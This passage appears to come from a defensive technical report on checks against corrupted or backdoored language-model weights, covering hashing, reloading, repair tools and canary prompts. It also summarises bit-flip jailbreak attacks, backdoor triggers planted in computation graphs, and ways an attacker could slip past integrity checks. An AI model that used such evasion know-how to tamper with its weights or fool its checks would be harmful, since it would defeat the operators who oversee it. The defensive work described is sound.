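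Repeating the request on the same machine uses fewer resources but detects fewer faults. Huang and colleagues generated the first token of each answer twice, which added 3.37 percent to the wait for that token and detected 82.2 percent of the simulated arithmetic faults that had lowered accuracy. This check would usually miss a corrupted weight, because the model would produce the same wrong token both times.

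A smaller checker model can detect corruption without being able to correct it. In the image-classifier experiments with flipped biases, a checker called DeepDyve flagged nearly every input. It then reran the main model, but this didn't restore the right answer because the main model still used the same corrupted parameters.

### Loading a clean copy

The operator can undo a change in the weights by reloading them from a signed copy. The developer signs the model's hash with a private key, and the server verifies it with the matching public key. An intruder who replaces both the file and its hash still can't produce a valid signature.

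The server should check the weights again once they are in GPU memory, because an error could occur during loading. It also has to discard any copy in the page cache before reloading, or it may load the same error again. If a drive delivers 7 gigabytes per second, reading 140 gigabytes takes 20 seconds. Reloading once an hour would take about 0.6 percent of the time and also remove errors that no check had found.

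*LM-Fix* can repair the weights without reloading the whole model. It stores extra data equal to 1.9 to 5 percent of the model's size, which is enough to recalculate up to 50 wrong weights per layer. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that this repair is more than 100 times as fast as reloading. The speed matters most for a device that would have to download the model again.

A repair doesn't stop an attacker from flipping the same weak cell again. Before reloading the weights, the operator should save the damaged copy as evidence. *BitFlipScope* can locate individual flipped bits if it has a clean copy to compare against, but without one it can only narrow the damage down to a block of layers.

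### Which attacks have these checks faced?

Most of the tests on language models used random faults. Tahmasivand and colleagues also tried *PrisonBreak* and a similar attack on a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Their check detected every variant, which used 5 to 25 simulated bit flips. The attacker knew the model's weights but did not try to avoid the test prompt.

| Check | Faults tested on language models | Result | Extra cost | Did the attacker know of the check? |
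|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompt, Tahmasivand and colleagues | Random single flips and two targeted attacks | 91.1–99.8% of random flips, all targeted attacks | 1.0–7.7% more time | No |
| Random integer check, Napolean and colleagues | Arithmetic faults | No remaining silent errors observed | 30% less throughput | No attacker |
| Selected matrix checksums, Huang and colleagues | Random single flips | 80–90% of accuracy loss prevented | About 31% of a full check's work | No attacker |
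| First token generated twice, Huang and colleagues | Random arithmetic faults | 82.2% of harmful faults detected | 3.37% longer wait for the first token | No attacker |

An attacker who knew the test prompt could search for damaging bit flips that leave the prompt's result unchanged. The test compares results exactly, so such flips would be hard to find, but nobody has shown how hard. A cryptographic hash of all the weights doesn't have this weakness, because knowing how the hash works doesn't help an attacker find a change it misses.

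### What the checks don't cover

A hash of the weights doesn't cover the code that uses them, such as the matrix library that Lin and colleagues altered in *GPUBreach*. A canary could also miss altered code that misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger.

*ShadowLogic* (2025) describes how to plant such a trigger in the computation graph, the part of a model file that lists the operations and their order. It recommends hashing or signing the graph as well as the weights. That would protect the file, but the operator would also have to keep checking the code in memory.

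Changed page tables can be even harder to notice. If an attacker uses them only to read data, the weights and answers stay correct, so none of these checks would detect the attack.

The checks are also unreliable if the machine that runs them is compromised. An attacker with root access can replace the stored hash, skip the check or make it report success. The attacker could also restore the correct weights just before each check and corrupt them again afterwards. A separate machine that sends test prompts at unpredictable times would make this harder, but the compromised server could pass those prompts to a clean copy of the model. An operator who suspects this level of access has to take the server out of service and reinstall its software from a trusted source, because reloading the weights alone would leave the attacker in control.
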